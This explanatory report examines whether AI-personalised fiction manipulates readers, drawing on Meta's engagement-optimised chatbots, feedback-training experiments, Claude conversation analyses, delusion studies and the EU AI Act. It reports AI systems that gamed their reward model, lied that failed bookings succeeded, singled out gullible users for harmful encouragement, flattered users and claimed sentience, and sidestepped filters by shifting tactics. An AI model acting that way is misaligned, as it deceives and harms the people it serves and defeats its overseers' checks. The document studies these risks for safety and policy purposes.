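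The training loop ran more slowly and applied to all users at once. After each release, the researchers sampled users' conversations and paid annotators to choose the more engaging of two replies. They trained a reward model to predict those choices, then trained the chat model to produce replies that the reward model scored highly. Between August 2024 and April 2025 they released eight new versions, about one every five weeks. They tested each version by randomly assigning users to either it or the existing one and comparing the two groups over a week.

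Seven of the eight new versions increased engagement. The largest gain in breadth, which measures how regularly people used the characters, was 8.8%, equivalent to someone going from chatting two days a week to about 2.2. The largest gain in depth, which measures how much people used the characters if they used them at all, was 19.4%.

In one comparison, they tested the value of speed directly by training the same model twice, once on conversations with the latest version and once on conversations with earlier versions. Training on the newer conversations led to 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth, as one would expect if a model's weaknesses change with each update.

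Pictures increased engagement too. Letting users ask for images raised breadth by 1.7%. The next version, which could also add pictures without being asked, gained another 2.1%, although it included other improvements.

The loop can also drive people away. The reward model scored the twelfth version's replies higher 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but the depth of real users' chats fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. The chat model had learned to produce replies that scored well with the reward model instead of replies that users liked, and had also begun to use far more emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. A service that tested stories on a simulated Ruth would face the same problem, because the simulation might give a high rating to an episode that bored her.

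Over the 15 versions, including those before the public launch, the share of the characters' replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share that sounded preachy fell from about 25% to under 18%. Most users probably welcomed this, but the change could also remove some useful warnings, because a character who interrupts Ruth's story to mention her pension might well count as preachy. The user tests measured engagement, not whether anyone's beliefs changed.

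Other companies have published much less. Nie and colleagues describe the methods of Character.AI and the companion app Replika as opaque, so it is hard to say how far these services personalise beyond the conversation. The market is also changing, as OpenAI has closed Sora and Character.AI has announced an end to open-ended role-play for users under 18.

### Training a model on users' approval

Meta's researchers relied mainly on paid annotators, but it would be cheaper to reward a model for each thumbs-up from a user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what might happen if a company did that. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. The model talked to users, who rated its replies, and the researchers trained it on those ratings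 and repeated the process.

Other language models simulated all of the users, playing people seeking therapy, booking travel, asking whether to try something harmful or discussing politics. Within a few rounds, the trained model told users that failed bookings had succeeded, agreed with extreme political views and encouraged people to do things that would hurt them.

In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated clients "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. These clients' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in them and gave the other 98% sensible advice. This is the finding most relevant to personalised media, because the model told the clients apart by their background information, which is the kind of information a profile contains.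 The result held even when the descriptions didn't say that the clients were gullible.

Using safety examples for up to three-quarters of the training data did little to reduce the harmful advice. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking people out of their trips instead, for instance by questioning the weather in New York. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no difference between the manipulative models and the original.

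The simulation can't show how many real people would give such ratings. Williams and colleagues wrote instructions that made some users reward bad advice, and the model learned to identify those users during training. They argue that even a small minority of such users is enough to create the danger. This is reasonable, but a real service would have noisier ratings and less useful descriptions of its users. The experiments also used models with at most 27 billion parameters and conversations of only a turn or two. When the researchers tried training over as many as ten turns, training was too unstable to produce a clear increase in harm.

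Later work with real users supports parts of this account. Nie and colleagues found that people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so a model trained on those ratings could learn to flatter. Partly for this reason, they decided not to train directly on users' reactions. But to help choose training examples, they did use predictions of whether a person would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

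Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied user ratings of Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of them work. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which a user could come away with false beliefs, or let the AI make moral judgements or important personal decisions for them. In a sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, probably because many of them had already expressed regret.

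These ratings suggest that the incentive in the simulation exists among real users. They don't show that an individual would have preferred the harmful reply, because nobody chose between two replies to the same message. People who rate conversations may also not be typical of users.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's usual training would make disempowering replies more common. They used a preference model, which predicts what people want from a reply, to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts. This did not much change how often the replies were disempowering. That is a better result than for Williams's model, but the preference model had learned to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. A reward for completed episodes would not include honesty or harmlessness.

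### Adapting to a pulse

Ruth can control what she types but not how her pupils dilate. *Sensed but Not Told* reports an experiment on whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it receives involuntary signals like this. Twenty-four people wore virtual-reality headsets with built-in sensors. Each had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they already held.

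In two of the four conversations, the software sent the chatbot data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since the chatbot's last message. It also instructed the chatbot to infer the person's state and adjust its tone, without mentioning the signals. Participants wore the same headset throughout, and during the first two conversations they didn't know that the chatbot could receive this data.

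Before they found out, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without. Across all four conversations, using the signals was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). Opinions moved towards that position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without. With so few people, the true effect could easily be much smaller.

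It is unclear whether the signals made the difference, because the chatbot received them together with an instruction to read the person's emotions and adapt, and in the other conversations it received neither. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in nearly all the replies when the chatbot had both, in 15% when it had only the instruction and in 3% when it had only the signals. So the signals did affect what it wrote, but nobody checked whether it had read anyone's emotions correctly.

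The researchers could test whether knowing the user's heart rate made the chatbot more persuasive by giving it the same instruction with a stranger's heart rate. If it were just as persuasive, its advantage would have come from a change of style. Its style did change, since on average 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark when it had the signals, compared with 92% when it didn't. People may have found plain statements more convincing than questions.

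Halfway through, the experimenter told participants about the signals. The advantage in rated persuasiveness then fell from 1.42 points to 0.33, but the effect on opinions did not clearly fall. Since the announcement always came before the third conversation, tiredness or familiarity could also explain the lower ratings. One participant knew that the chatbot was using the signals but couldn't tell how.

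This loop takes less than a minute, because the chatbot receives new signals before each reply. A serial that Ruth watched in a headset could in principle change mid-scene when her pulse rose. But the experiment used arguments, and a racing heart is harder to interpret in a story, since Ruth might be worried about the heroine's loan or might have just run upstairs.

### What logs of long conversations show

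Long role-play with a chatbot is the closest everyday equivalent to Ruth's serial, because each reply depends on what came before. Some people have come to believe false things during these conversations.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model rather than a role-play service. But one person repeatedly took part in sexual role-play and asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality. The user kept refining this message and pasted it into new conversations to carry the personality over, which a memory feature can do automatically. The chatbot claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior".

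The researchers used a language model to label the messages. The model labelled 15.5% of users' messages as showing signs of delusional thinking, and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as claiming or suggesting that the chatbot was sentient. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages flattered or affirmed the user. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to suggest that it was sentient.

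These percentages can't be used to estimate how common such experiences are. Many of the participants came from a support group, some had already appeared in the press, and the researchers left out logs that showed no signs of delusions. The labels are also uncertain, since they agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time on a test sample. The researchers had to revise their instructions repeatedly to separate role-play from sincere statements. That is the hardest distinction to get right for anyone studying fiction, because a sentence like "I wake them up" could be a line of dialogue or a belief about real machines.

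*DelusionEval* (2026) turns the transcripts of 18 such users into a test for newer chatbots, and compares their replies with the originals. The newer chatbots still behaved in ways associated with delusional spirals. The test measures only what the chatbots write, so it can't show whether a new user would believe it.

Sharma and colleagues give a better idea of how often such conversations occur. They analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Claude models sorted the conversations so that the researchers could study them without reading users' messages. The table gives the number of conversations per 100,000.

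| What the models found | Per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 76 |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | 48 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 18 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 330 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. When a chatbot risked distorting someone's beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with them. In most of these cases, the user built on the reply and the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Conversations in which people asked for moral verdicts were more likely to stay at the same level.

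Some of these conversations appear to have affected users' circumstances. In one group of about 50, people had accepted elaborate conspiracy theories, and some had ended relationships, lost money or put themselves in legal danger as a result. In another group of similar size, people had sent messages that Claude had written or coached them on, often to a partner or relative. Many regretted it, and one felt that "it wasn't me". These are users' own accounts, summarised by a language model, and Sharma and colleagues warn that the summaries weren't always accurate. Even so, this is some of the most direct evidence that personalised AI text can change people's lives.

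The rates could be too low, because a person who regrets taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so, and because the analysis looked at each conversation separately and would miss a change that took weeks. They could also be too high, because some of the conversations in which users treated the AI as an authority were creative role-play, where calling a character "Master" may not show real deference. In one group of conversations with severe emotional attachment, however, more than half of the users said explicitly that the relationship was real and not role-play.

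The figures also come from a single week on one company's chatbot, which people use most often for software. A service built around role-play might have far higher rates. Anthropic has an interest in how its product looks, but Sharma and colleagues published the prompts they used, so other companies could run the same analysis.

### The lawsuits over Character.AI

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died. She alleged that he had become dependent on role-play with the service's characters, and that the company had designed a dangerous product and failed to protect or warn children. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to go ahead. At that stage the judge had to assume the allegations were true and decide only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so she did not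 decide whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, as had the parties in several similar cases. The settlement leaves open what a jury would have decided about the design of the characters or their effect on the boy.

General-purpose chatbots have also faced legal action. Moore and colleagues report that two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging harms that included dependency, addiction and delusions. The following month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand protections against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The lawsuits and the letter show how seriously families and officials take the problem, but accusations and demands don't establish that chatbots caused harm. The lawsuits may eventually reveal more, because courts can force companies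 to hand over complete logs and internal test results that researchers rarely see.

### Whether heavy use causes the harm

People may turn to chatbots because they are already in distress. Sharma and colleagues found more disempowerment potential in conversations with more vulnerable users, which fits this explanation but would also fit if vulnerable people were easier to influence. Both could be true. About a quarter of users who relied heavily on Claude appeared to have no working support from other people, but a single conversation can't show whether they lost that support before or after they began to rely on Claude.

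The same uncertainty affects Moore and colleagues' finding about romantic messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages, even when the researchers allowed for how far the conversation had already gone. Declarations of love may keep people talking, but someone who is lonely and has the evening free is also more likely both to fall in love with a chatbot and to keep talking to it late into the night. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that these messages could be either a cause or a result of heavy use.

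Changes over time are also hard to interpret. In the ratings data, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. New Claude models came out around then, but the overall increase was gradual. Sharma and colleagues think users may also have become more willing to discuss their problems, or more vulnerable people may have started rating conversations.

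Meta's experiments rule out one version of this objection, that people's own needs entirely determine how much they use a chatbot. Randomly giving people a different model changed how much they used the chatbot, so a company can increase use by changing the model. The experiments measured only engagement, so they don't show whether the extra use made anyone more distressed or more credulous.

Users may also get bored and leave. The fitness trial found signs of habituation within about two weeks, whereas each of Meta's comparisons lasted one week. The five-day Google DeepMind trial suggested that repetition alone can produce changes that look like effects of personalisation.

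A product can look more absorbing than it is if its lighter users leave. If ten users chat for 10 minutes a week and another ten for 50, the average is 30 minutes. If the first ten get bored and quit, the average among those who remain rises to 50, although nobody is chatting longer than before. Meta's depth measure has this weakness because it counts only people who used the characters during the week. Meta's breadth measure would fall if people left, and it usually rose along with depth, so departures probably don't explain the gains in those weeks, though they could still matter over a year.

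The system also learns less from people who leave. Someone who gives up on the serial after three nights provides three nights of data, while Ruth provides a year's worth. Unless the company corrects for this imbalance, the stories will gradually come to suit the people who stay, who may include the loneliest. Nie and colleagues partly corrected for it by requiring at least a tenth of their training sample to come from the first turn of a conversation.

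Research on harm has a similar gap. It draws on people who joined a support group, sent in chat logs or sued, so it probably misses those who tried an AI companion for a week and found it dull. To compare them with people who become absorbed, researchers would have to recruit both before they start. They could measure everyone's distress and loneliness, then randomly assign them to a serial that adapts to their responses, an equally good one that doesn't, or no serial at all. After six months, they would need to interview everyone, including those who had stopped reading.

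## When the influence is manipulation and what limits it

An experiment could show that an adaptive serial made people resign without settling whether it had manipulated them. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, but philosophers disagree about what counts as bypassing it. As a result, a rule based on one definition can miss cases that clearly count as manipulation under another.

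Suppose Ruth reads the same fifty episodes, word for word, in three different situations:

- The requested serial: Ruth asks the service for stories that will give her the courage to quit.
- The recruiter's serial: Ruth asks only for stories about women like her. A recruitment agency that would earn a fee for filling her post secretly pays the service to have the heroines resign.
- The completion serial: Nobody chooses the theme. The company rewards its system for episodes that people finish, and the system learns that readers like Ruth finish the ones in which the heroine resigns.

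### Influence that the reader cannot see

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. It usually works by exploiting a weakness, such as a bias or an insecurity, and is more worrying the more closely it targets one person. Persuasion openly offers reasons or incentives, and coercion leaves only one acceptable option. In both cases, people know what is being done to them and can take it into account.

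They illustrate this with a woman who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. If her friends parade martinis in front of her, they are tempting her but not manipulating her, because she can see what they are doing. If other friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, they are manipulating her, even though the articles are true and she is better off sober.

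On this account the requested serial isn't manipulation, because Ruth knows what the stories are for and doesn't need to understand the psychology of absorption. Susser and colleagues similarly argue that graphic health warnings on cigarettes are not hidden influence, because smokers can roughly guess why they are there and how they work. But if the alcohol lobby had paid officials to introduce the warnings so that smokers would take up drinking, the public would have been manipulated. The recruiter's serial is almost the same as this alcohol lobby example.

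The completion serial is a harder case. Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if someone intends it to be hidden, partly because people already expect accidental influences they can't see. By that test, nobody has manipulated Ruth. Yet she might feel just as used if she learned that a system had found the theme by testing it on thousands of similar readers. Susser and colleagues also use a broader term, "manipulative practices", for strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A company that saw its readers becoming overconfident about resigning, and carried on without telling them, would come much closer to that description.

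The definition may also exclude too much. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives the example of guilt trips, which can be manipulative even when the target recognises them. In the requested serial, a heroine might tell Ruth that only a coward would stay another year. Ruth would recognise the pressure and might still give in. Susser and colleagues would say that she had acted on a bad reason, which seems too lenient on the service that wrote the line.

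### Influence that damages reasoning

Other philosophers focus on how manipulation affects a person's reasoning. As Susser and colleagues summarise Robert Noggle's theory, manipulators push beliefs away from the truth, desires away from what the person has reason to want, or emotions away from what suits the situation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein instead calls an influence manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect.

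The requested serial can be objectionable under either approach. Ruth asked for courage, but the episodes may also have raised her estimate of a new workshop's chances from one in two to four in five. If the first figure was right, her reasoning is now worse, regardless of who chose the theme. Her consent doesn't clearly cover this, because she didn't ask to be misled about the odds.

On this account, the recruiter's serial may not count as manipulation even when it should. If the episodes describe the risks fairly and resigning would suit Ruth, her beliefs and desires would meet the ideals, and the secret payment would be irrelevant. In Noggle's own version, the ideals are those the manipulator believes in, so a recruiter who sincerely thought Ruth would be happier elsewhere might not be manipulating her. Anne Barnhill's version uses the target's real interests, so sincerity is no excuse,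 but a secretly paid recruiter would still not be manipulating Ruth if the advice was good.

Fiction poses a problem for Sunstein's test. Absorbed readers tend to argue back less, so a gripping novel might fail the test because it engages their capacity to reflect too little. Susser and colleagues point out that how much reflection is enough is a question about values. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note a similar difficulty with a definition based on bypassed deliberation, faulty mental states and their consequences. The researchers who proposed it acknowledged that it might wrongly count a story that plays on emotions as harmful.

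### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues are mainly interested in systems that learn to manipulate without anyone wanting them to. They set out four things to investigate rather than offering a single definition. The completion serial shows how each would work.

A system has an incentive to influence people if its actions can change them in ways that increase its reward in training. If the reward depends only on whether Ruth finishes tonight's episode, a change in her beliefs after the last page is a by-product that doesn't affect the reward. If the reward covers the whole month, such a change may increase it, because an episode that convinces her that workshops succeed could make her more eager to read the next episode. This is one reason why Carroll and colleagues think longer-term optimisation creates more opportunities for manipulation.

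A system has intent, in their sense, if people can understand its behaviour as part of a reasoning or planning process aimed at some objective, whether or not the system is conscious. One possible check is to change the consequences of the behaviour and see whether the system adapts. If readers began abandoning episodes in which the heroine resigns, and the system soon stopped writing them, this would be evidence that it had used the theme to get readers to finish episodes.

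Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness, and that someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully agrees to it is being persuaded. The requested serial would therefore be persuasion, to the extent that Ruth understood what she was agreeing to. In the completion serial, she may know that an AI writes the episodes and that the company wants her to keep reading, but not that these facts explain why every heroine resigns.

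Judging whether a story harmed someone requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Ruth was already tired of her job, so her beliefs might have changed that year anyway. Carroll and colleagues discuss attempts to estimate such "natural shifts", but somebody must still decide which changes are bad. If Ruth earns less but sleeps better, people could reasonably disagree about whether the serial harmed her.

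The recruiter's serial fits this framework less well, because the incentive is the agency's fee, which need not appear in the system's training. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that an AI system's intention could be taken from its designers, the product's purpose, the user or the effects that someone could have foreseen. The foreseeable-effects test would also cover the completion serial, much as negligence law covers a builder who didn't intend a wall to collapse.

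### The trouble with a story that asserts nothing

A story about an invented woman whose workshop does well isn't false in the way a lie about a pension scheme is, because there is no workshop to check. Some real workshops do well too, so even a careful fact-checker might pass all fifty of Ruth's episodes.

The proportion may be what misleads. If 48 of 50 fictional workshops survive and only half of real ones do, a reader could greatly overestimate how many survive without having read a single false claim. Carroll and colleagues give a non-fiction example. Someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about recent crashes. All the crashes happened, but the selection suggests that flying is more dangerous than it is. A rule against false statements wouldn't cover either case.

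Labelling every episode "this is fiction" would not help much either, because that label made hardly any difference to Green and Brock's readers.

A better test would measure readers' beliefs. A company could ask people to estimate how many new workshops survive for three years, before and after a month of episodes, and compare their answers with official statistics and with those of a control group. It could also count how often the heroines succeed, but that count alone would be a poor test. Most romantic comedies end happily, yet few viewers conclude that most first dates lead to marriage, because people know the conventions of a genre and discount them to some extent. A regulator should be concerned about any gap between readers' beliefs and the facts that remains after this discount.

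### Whether personalised fiction differs from other art

All art influences people, and some of it is meant to. The makers of *MTV Shuga* set out to change viewers' sexual behaviour. If that was acceptable, it isn't obvious why Ruth's serial would need special treatment. One reply is that the service has private knowledge of Ruth, aims at her alone, and produces a text that nobody else can criticise.

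Private knowledge added little persuasive power on average in the political experiments, but a small average effect can include a serious effect on a few people. Williams and colleagues' model used clients' background information to identify the few who would reward harmful encouragement. Such knowledge is dangerous when a system uses it to find a weakness, but a sister who knows all about Ruth's debts and writes her a story to cheer her up hasn't manipulated her.

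Aiming a message at one person doesn't by itself make it manipulative either, since love letters are also written for one person. Targeting matters more when the sender's interests differ from the reader's and the reader doesn't know. An undisclosed payment could also make an ordinary published novel manipulative. Susser and colleagues' examples of manipulation include marketers who arrange for products to appear casually in films, even though everyone in the cinema sees the same film.

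The strongest part of the reply is that personalised media has no shared text. La Ferrara and colleagues could count the children in 115 Brazilian soap operas because everyone had watched the same ones. No reviewer will notice that all of Ruth's heroines resign, and a thousand other readers with similar serials have no way to compare them. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who warns that companies may produce so many personalised versions of their marketing that they can't monitor them all or recover them later.

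This is more a problem of accountability than of persuasive power. In the Nigerian trial of *MTV Shuga*, varying whom people watched with made no significant difference to the show's effects. A service could partly fix the problem by keeping its episodes and letting independent researchers analyse a sample, with readers' permission or with their details removed. The reply therefore gives good reasons for inspecting personalised fiction more closely than novels, but it doesn't show that personalising a story is manipulative in itself.

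### Writing assistants with a hidden slant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on covert influence in AI-assisted writing. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a language model configured to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. Five hundred independent judges then assessed the opinions in the posts, and the writers completed a survey about their own views.

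The slanted assistant affected both the posts and the survey answers. The survey answers suggest that some people adopted the assistant's view rather than only accepting convenient text they disagreed with, although they may have wanted their answers to match what they had just written. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues reported a similar shift in attitudes on societal issues in a 2024 paper, which *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) cites.

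*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation for this. A suggestion appears while the writer is still deciding what to say, so it draws her attention and makes some ideas feel more natural to pursue than others. She then adapts the suggestion to her own tone and experience, and the system's framing becomes part of her reasoning. The researchers describe their work as "not strictly causal", so this remains a hypothesis. It would apply well to interactive fiction, in which Ruth writes her own character's lines.

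Whole-paragraph suggestions seem to influence opinions more than shorter ones, according to the summary of earlier research in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024). If so, finished episodes might influence Ruth more than single-word prompts would, though she would also be doing less of the writing.

A slant can exist without anyone planning it. The same summary describes Indian writers who portrayed their own festivals and foods in more generic or exotic terms when an AI assistant helped them write. Like the completion serial, the assistant seems to have steered its users in a direction nobody chose.

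The As-If Machine, in which people co-write stories about their own lives, worked more openly. Ashkinaze and colleagues told participants the general scenario beforehand, and argue that people who write their own story and can refuse each suggestion are at less risk than people who passively read AI text. This argument is plausible but incomplete, because Jakesch's participants also wrote their own posts and the slant still affected them. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that another operator could leave out the disclosure, choose a different scenario and make the system steer more strongly.

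Their satellite experiment also shows that disclosed influence can be strong. Participants were told the topic in advance, as the hidden-influence account requires, and their opinions still moved. Because every participant received this disclosure, the experiments can't show whether it weakened the effect.

### Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act

Ruth's county council could be in Ireland, in which case the EU's AI Act would apply to her chatbot. Article 5(1)(a) of the Act bans certain kinds of manipulation outright. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must be met:

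1. A company or other operator places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour. It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
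4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

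Under the guidelines, the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques can apply even when no human intended to manipulate anyone, for instance when a system learned such techniques from its training data or from human feedback. The ban doesn't apply if the manipulation is incidental and the provider took suitable precautions. The guidelines also list highly persuasive messages based on someone's personal data as an example of a manipulative technique, if they influence people to the point of significant harm.

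All three of Ruth's serials meet the first condition, because a company offers the service. (Ruth has no duties of her own under the Act when she uses it for purely personal purposes.)

The requested serial would probably not meet the second condition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the guidelines allow lawful persuasion, including emotional appeals that are transparent and accurate. But the ban can apply even to a system with a good purpose. In one of the Commission's examples, it covers a wellbeing chatbot that is meant to encourage healthy habits but exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them into dangerous exercise. The serial could raise the same issue if it played on Ruth's dread of work to make her resign before she had thought about her mortgage.

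The recruiter's serial has a hidden sponsor and the objective of changing Ruth's behaviour, so a regulator could make a good case on the second and third conditions. The case could still fail on the fourth, which concerns significant harm. If council workers who resign usually find similar jobs within a month, such harm isn't likely, and the agency could manipulate Ruth without breaking this law. But the ban could apply even if Ruth was not harmed, provided that workers who resign usually lose pension rights or fall behind on their mortgages.

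The law goes further than Susser and colleagues' definition in the case of the completion serial, because it doesn't require anyone to intend the effect. The arguments would be about whether the manipulation was incidental, what the company could have foreseen and what it did to prevent harm. The company's own experiments might be the best evidence. If 9% of readers who received the completion serial resigned, compared with 6% of those who received another serial, a regulator wouldn't need to prove which individuals would otherwise have stayed. The guidelines require only sufficient indication that such effects are likely.

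Regulators normally consider the effect on an average member of the affected group. The Commission accepts that this may not work for highly personalised manipulation, so regulators can examine the effect on a specific person instead. This is sensible for fiction tailored to one reader, but it makes proof harder. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the overall threshold is high and partly subjective. It adds that the EU's data protection law requires personal data to be used fairly, and that the Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. A case about how a service used Ruth's profile might be easier to bring under those laws.

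The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission approved the text of its guidelines, which it planned to adopt formally once it had translated them. The translations are now on its website, and it probably adopted the guidelines on 29 July 2025, the date under which the website Deceptive Patterns lists them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

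According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a later package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, initially did not change the list of banned practices, although some governments and members of the European Parliament wanted to extend it. The final law entered into force in July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published that month by The National Law Review, reports new bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, neither of which concerns persuasive stories.

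### What developers test

The Commission expects providers to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation before they release a system. These include technical measures, restrictions on use, user controls and clear information. The expectation applies to general-purpose chatbots as well as specialised ones. The Commission doesn't prescribe a test for stories or video.

Some published work by developers shows how far such a test would differ from their usual measurements. Meta measured engagement with its AI characters, not belief. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude came much closer to a test for manipulation, but it judged the text of conversations and didn't compare people's beliefs before and after a story. A system could pass that kind of assessment by never saying anything false, yet still write fifty episodes in which every workshop succeeds.

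### Disclosure

A label can only help if it gives the reader a fact that matters to them. Ruth already knows that an AI writes her episodes, so labelling them as AI-written adds nothing. The evidence on such notices is discouraging. In Mattea Sim's experiment, knowing that an AI had written the accident summary didn't protect people's memories. Telling people that a chatbot could read their pulse didn't clearly reduce its effect on their opinions.

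The label "A recruitment agency paid for this story" might work better, because it gives Ruth a reason to doubt the theme. Researchers could test this by giving the recruiter's serial to three groups, one with no label, one with an AI label and one with a label naming the sponsor. Even if all three groups changed their minds equally, Ruth could still use the sponsor label to decide whether to keep reading. For the completion serial, the company would have to explain that its system favours themes that keep people reading, which is accurate but rather easy to ignore.

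### Control over profiles

Letting Ruth see and edit her profile would protect her privacy and help her correct mistakes, such as a listing for a mortgage she has already paid off. It would probably not make the stories much less persuasive on average, because personal data seems to add little to their effect.

The benefit could be much larger for someone whose profile reveals a weakness. But deleting the words "easily led" might not be enough, since Williams and colleagues' model could still identify vulnerable clients whose descriptions didn't call them gullible. A service that keeps a record of what Ruth finishes could also relearn much of what she deleted.

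Carroll and colleagues discuss asking people about their "meta-preferences", or what they want their preferences and habits to be. A service could ask Ruth how much time she would like to spend on the serial next month, and ask her afterwards whether she approves of how she has changed. Her answers would give the service a goal besides completion. But companies often profit from ignoring the first answer, and the second is hard to interpret if the serial has also changed what Ruth approves of.

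### Limits on optimisation

The most direct safeguard for the completion serial is to stop rewarding completion, or to reward it only up to a point. Carroll and colleagues also describe penalising a system for influencing people and training it to ignore some of the ways it could do so. But banning all influence would defeat the purpose of many useful systems. Software that chooses maths exercises is supposed to change what students believe about maths, and the requested serial is supposed to make Ruth braver.

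The evidence on partial limits is mixed. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, neither safety examples nor filtering reliably stopped the manipulation. Sharma and colleagues got a better result with a preference model that also rewarded honesty and harmlessness. This suggests that the choice of reward matters more than a filter added later, but the comparison is weak because the two studies used very different methods.

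A limit on the system's reward also has to apply to how the company chooses which versions to release. Carroll and colleagues point out that repeatedly retraining a system and keeping the versions that earn the most can favour manipulative strategies, even if no single version is trained to pursue long-term engagement. If the service stopped rewarding completion but still released whichever new version kept the most subscribers, Ruth's heroines might all be resigning in the opening scene again after ten releases.
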